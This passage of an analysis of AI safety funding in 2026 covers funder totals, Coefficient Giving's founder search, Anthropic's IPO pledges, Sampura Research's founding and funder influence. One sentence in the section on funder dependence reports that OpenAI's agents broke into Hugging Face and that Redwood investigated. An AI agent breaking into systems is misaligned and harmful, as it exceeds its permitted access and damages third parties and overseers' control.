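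| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Five smaller funders together | $51 million | $80 million |
| **Total** | **$541 million** | **$1.78 billion** |

Many of these figures are estimates. Longview's 2026 figure, for example, is double what it reported for the first half of the year. Some money may also be counted twice where one funder gives through another. But even if the 2026 total is a third too high, funding has more than doubled in a year.

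Funders mostly say they lack people, which is slightly different from lacking organizations. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. In *Project Tailwind*, its public call for founders, it writes that "institutions need founders" and that top talent is the bottleneck. It also says its own staff time is the main limit on its impact, but it still expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones.

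A commenter who sometimes helps the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants found this hard to believe. He named five existing organizations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. If he is right, a funder could give these organizations $50 million and have it used well, without recruiting any founders.

Muehlhauser gave several general reasons why good organizations might still have funding gaps. Some want to rely less on Coefficient Giving, and other funders' money is scarcer. Some could use more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar. Others are waiting for its staff to review them. A funder has good reason to look for new organizations when existing ones don't meet its bar, but not when it simply hasn't reviewed them yet. Reviewing a known team takes much less work than creating a new one, so a funder that is short of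 staff should usually finish its reviews first.

Searching for founders costs a rich funder more than it appears to, because its staff could spend that time making grants. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. At that rate, someone who spends four months on a single search could have moved $10 million instead, which is far more than their salary. Plentiful money therefore lowers the bar for new organizations, but it also means that each search for founders displaces more grantmaking. This is a good reason to use scouts and referral bounties, as Tailwind does, since they shift some of the search to people outside the funder.

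### Money from the stock market

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard 2026, Associated Press) reported that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Earlier in the year, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledge at about $37.8 billion, and a fall in the share price could shrink it as quickly as it grew.

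Employees may give a lot too, and Anthropic matches their gifts of shares. But many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so an organization that needs money for 2027 shouldn't count on these gifts yet.

The company also has its own fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to it (about $75 billion at the listing valuation), subject to stockholder approval. Possible uses it mentions include gifts to traditional charities and help for workers affected by AI. Anthropic rules out using these shares for lobbying or political giving, so the fund is unlikely to help a new group that wants to campaign for AI laws.

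Before the listing, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, estimated how much the new donors would give in total (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He said they would give roughly $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed and the donors spent 10% of their assets annually. This figure covers every cause, from global health to animal welfare. Berger had "basically no idea" how much of it would come through Coefficient Giving.

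Other people expect the money to arrive faster than charities can use it. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the money could support the equivalent of 100 GiveWells. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that spending such money well is hard.

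Coefficient Giving argues that a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years, because organizations need time to hire and make plans. This is a good argument for acting soon, but it applies as much to expanding existing organizations as to founding new ones.

Coefficient Giving has also sought new global health funds that could each distribute $100 million or more from other donors. Its *Request for Proposals* offers $200,000 to $10 million to develop a fund. People who have an idea for a fund but don't want to run it can also apply, and can use the first grant to look for a manager. This is the idea-first method again, except that an applicant can supply the idea and do the recruiting. Coefficient Giving planned to make at least ten of these early grants, with final decisions by mid-December 2026.

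### Sampura Research

Rishub Jain and Joshua Jacob, two former Google researchers, started the nonprofit Sampura Research in 2026 to pursue their own idea of combining people and AI into better "judges", which assess whether an AI system has behaved correctly and as people intended. NDTV Profit reported that they had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. The founders' announcement, *Sampura Research human AI complementarity for alignment*, rounds the total to $11 million and attributes all of it to Coefficient Giving.

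No incubator seems to have been involved, as neither the founders' announcement nor the news report mentions one. Jain had been developing the idea for years, first at Google DeepMind and then in his own time. In autumn 2025 he led a project on it through SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, with $16,000 from SPAR and $2,000 of his own. SPAR provided $20,000 for the next round. Jain asked for more in his Manifund proposal, *Human AI complementarity for identifying harm*, and received $30,000 through the platform.

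Jain, who had considered becoming an independent researcher, then asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover research expenses. Its staff encouraged him to return with a more ambitious proposal. Coefficient Giving probably had a lot to do with Sampura becoming an organization of this size, though it didn't supply the idea or the founder. The $11 million is more than 300 times what Jain received through Manifund a few months earlier.

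In this case, hosting the project at an existing organization had already failed. In a 2024 paper, Jain and colleagues at DeepMind found that people and AI together were modestly better at spotting problems than AI alone. Jain thought he had barely begun, but his colleagues disagreed, and he left the team. An established institution's staff and reputation are little help to a project it doesn't want to pursue.

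Jain's former colleagues may be right. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, also questioned the plan, arguing that the industry relies too much on general benchmarks and needs tests for particular uses. Sampura is too young to have results. Its founding shows that a funder can find a founder who has a plan, and that asking the founder for a bigger plan may sometimes achieve more than writing one for them. But few applicants have spent about seven years at a leading AI company, as Jain had, and a funder that only waited for people like him would leave many gaps unfilled.

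### Who controls the organization?

A charity's board can usually change its strategy and dismiss its director. A funder can vote on these decisions only if it has a board seat, but it can write conditions into a grant. Rethink Priorities planned to have an advisory committee govern its university project at first, while CE leaves its founders in charge. Coefficient Giving tells Tailwind applicants about salaries, grant sizes and legal forms, but not whether it expects a board seat or a say in changes to the mission. Founders should settle both points before accepting the money. If they begin under a fiscal sponsor, they should also ask what the sponsor can veto.

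A funder can have a lot of influence without a board seat. Tailwind's smallest grants last 9 to 18 months, after which most founders will need another grant. If they decide halfway through that the funder's idea is wrong, their board may be free to change course, but they will still want the funder to agree. Coefficient Giving tends to reshape projects to suit their founders, which may make such a disagreement less likely.

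Preparing for the funder to leave is harder. Sampura's grant provides $7 million for the first year. Manifund expects to give $6 million to the whole field in 2026, and BlueDot $4 million, so neither could replace the grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could, but it would have to spend almost a quarter of its expected $30 million on one organization.

When founders took their idea from a funder that later stops paying, other funders may see the organization as that funder's project and wonder why it stopped. The best protection is to find a second funder early. In its cancelled call, ARIA required founders to bring promises from others worth a fifth of its own £18 million. Such a rule would slow a launch but would show whether anyone else believed in the idea.

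A second funder adds less security if its money comes from the same source as the first funder's. Coefficient Giving depends mainly on one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna told Stanford PACS that the organization directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, about a fifth of the more than $1 billion total given in Berger (2026), *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The couple were early investors in Anthropic, though they have moved that stake into a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large share of OpenAI, and many of the expected new donors work at Anthropic. If investors lost confidence in AI companies, several of these funders could have less to give at the same time.

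Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Her main example is Redwood, which received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Berger says that Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. OpenAI brought Redwood in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI developer site Hugging Face in July 2026. An organization that checks AI companies should be especially careful about relying on donors whose wealth depends on those companies, though Redwood's funding doesn't mean its findings were biased.

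### Does one funder's list narrow the field?

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 56% of the expected 2026 giving by the nine funders above. If it also chooses the ideas and the founders, the whole field could overlook what its staff overlook. People seeking grants have a reason to propose what its grantmakers already like. If Coefficient Giving had agreed with Jain's colleagues, for instance, he would have had few other places to ask for $7 million.

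One argument for incubation is that it adds organizations with their own leaders, staff and boards, who can disagree with the funder and with each other. Giving the same money to Redwood or Epoch would make existing views more dominant, so incubation may narrow the range of views in the field less than expanding existing organizations does. Coefficient Giving's own teams also plan for different futures, with one working on what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years and the others preparing for a range of dates.

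This reply is strongest for organizations that have found other funding. Until then, it is risky for founders to disagree with their funder. It would help to have, as evidence, a list of incubated organizations that dropped the funder's original idea, or published something the funder disliked, and still had their grants renewed, but nobody seems to have compiled one.

A large funder can also let other people choose which grants to make. Lightcone Commons, announced in 2026, has initial funding from Moskovitz, the investor Jaan Tallinn and others. It uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantmaking process and aims to run four rounds a year. Its expected giving for 2026 is $20 million, or 2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety.
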